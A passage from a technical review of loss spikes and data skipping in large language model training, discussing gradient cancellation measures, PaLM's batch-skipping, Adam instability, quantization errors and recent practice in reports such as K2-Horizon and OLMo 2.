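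*GRAIN* found that gradients within a batch cancelled more often in a failed training run than in a successful one. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two runs differed only in their random seed, but one reached 84.5% accuracy and the other ended at 52.7%, little better than guessing. At each step, *GRAIN* split the batch into two random groups. It counted a "cancellation" when the groups' gradients had a negative cosine and their average length fell within the lowest quarter of values from the successful run. Cancellations occurred on 43.2% of the failed run's steps and 12.4% of the successful run's steps.

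This large difference may have little to do with conflict. If the gradients were pure noise, half of all cosines would be negative. In the successful run, a quarter of the steps have short gradients by definition, so chance would give a rate of about 12.5%, almost exactly the measured one. In the failed run, chance would give 43.2% if about 86% of the steps had short gradients. The count may therefore mostly show that the failed run had got stuck where gradients are short, in which case gradient length alone might have been just as good a warning.

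### Skipping data at loss spikes

Developers of large language models sometimes skip data, but usually because the training loss suddenly jumps (a loss spike) or a gradient is unusually long. A well-known case is PaLM, Google's language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that PaLM had roughly 20 spikes during training.

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, recount how the PaLM team dealt with loss spikes, as the team reported in 2022. The engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When they later trained on the skipped batches with the model in a different state, those batches caused no spike. The data was harmful only in combination with a particular state of the model,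 so skipping it avoided the spike but did not remove data that was bad in itself.

Molybog and colleagues saw similar spikes at Meta in a model with 546 billion weights. The model recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps without skipping anything. They attribute the spikes to Adam, which can make large updates that are almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. In their theory, this happens when successive gradients become correlated.

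A simple calculation shows that Adam moves a weight further when its successive gradients are correlated. If they are independent noise, Adam's running average mostly cancels them, and with the usual momentum of 0.9 the weight typically moves by about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the gradients are identical, it moves by the full learning rate, 4.4 times as far. High agreement between successive steps would then be the danger sign, as Xu and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning on old answers. Filtering for high agreement between microbatches would not protect against this. Meta's evidence is incomplete because the team did not train a comparable model with another optimizer.

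In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used very high learning rates to provoke loss spikes in small language models. They then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

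One of the spikes shows that the text itself may matter little. The model had a loss of 610 when completing the word "Commandery". Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the normalization layers prevented these fast spikes in all five pairs of runs, without removing any data.

Chen and colleagues also studied failures that appear only after long training, and traced them to rounding errors in the layer that predicts the next token. At the highest learning rate, all five runs failed with standard 16-bit arithmetic in that layer and none failed with 32-bit arithmetic, so skipping batches would be the wrong fix.

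Training data sometimes causes spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that repeated phrases can cause spikes, so the developers removed those phrases before training. In contrast, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) could not link its spikes to particular data, and found that they came earlier with smaller batches.

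The length of a gradient is often a better sign than its direction that a microbatch is abnormal. Suppose that eight microbatch gradients are perpendicular, seven of them have length 1, and the eighth has length 50. Their average has a cosine of 0.999 with the long one. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens the average to a fixed length, would leave that direction unchanged. A strict cosine filter would skip the whole update because the cosine between every pair of gradients is zero. Comparing lengths before averaging would identify the one microbatch to leave out.

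### Current practice

Recent teams skip far fewer updates than a cosine filter would. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) notes that training for all recent Olmo models skips steps with an abnormally long gradient, but very rarely. In the *OPEN-1B* run, a gradient longer than 5 made the program skip five updates. Only two batches triggered this rule, so the run skipped 10 of its 80,957 updates, or about 0.01%.

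*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a training method for the Ling models that reuses skipped data. When the loss spikes, the program skips the update and mixes its data into later batches at random. If the spike continues, the program also lowers the learning rate. Reusing the data fits the PaLM finding, because the same data may be harmless once the model has changed. It also avoids the permanent loss of unusual examples that filtering can cause.

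Many spikes need no response. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes letting training continue through a narrow spike and going back to an earlier checkpoint for a cluster of wide ones. *BioMatrix* (2026), which covers models trained on biological sequences and text, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. Held-out loss was essentially the same, and training had recovered without intervention.

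The most detailed recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. When training of the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, hit a spike, the team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases they went back further, by up to 4,217 steps.

One episode looks much like PaLM's. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the team restarted from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again within a few steps. After a restart from step 196,000, the model passed the same point normally. If the replay used the same data in the same order, as the repeated timing suggests, the state of the model mattered more than the batch. But new spikes soon followed, and the program restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500 before going back to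 step 200,000 got training past them.

The gradient length gave little warning of spikes. A gradient one standard deviation longer than usual (on a logarithmic scale) went with nearly double the odds of a spike in the next ten steps, but had no measurable link to spikes 11 to 100 steps later. The team suspects that the late rise is already part of the spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that dramatic jumps in gradient length often came before loss spikes, which is consistent with this result if the jumps came only a few steps earlier.

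Agreement between microbatches might give an earlier warning of spikes, and researchers could test this with the public data and checkpoints from *K2-Horizon*. The 7-billion-weight model had 403 spikes in about 1.1 million steps, an average of one every 2,700. Researchers could restart the model from several checkpoints, record the cosine between the gradients of fixed-size microbatches, and see whether the cosine changes more often before a spike than at other times.
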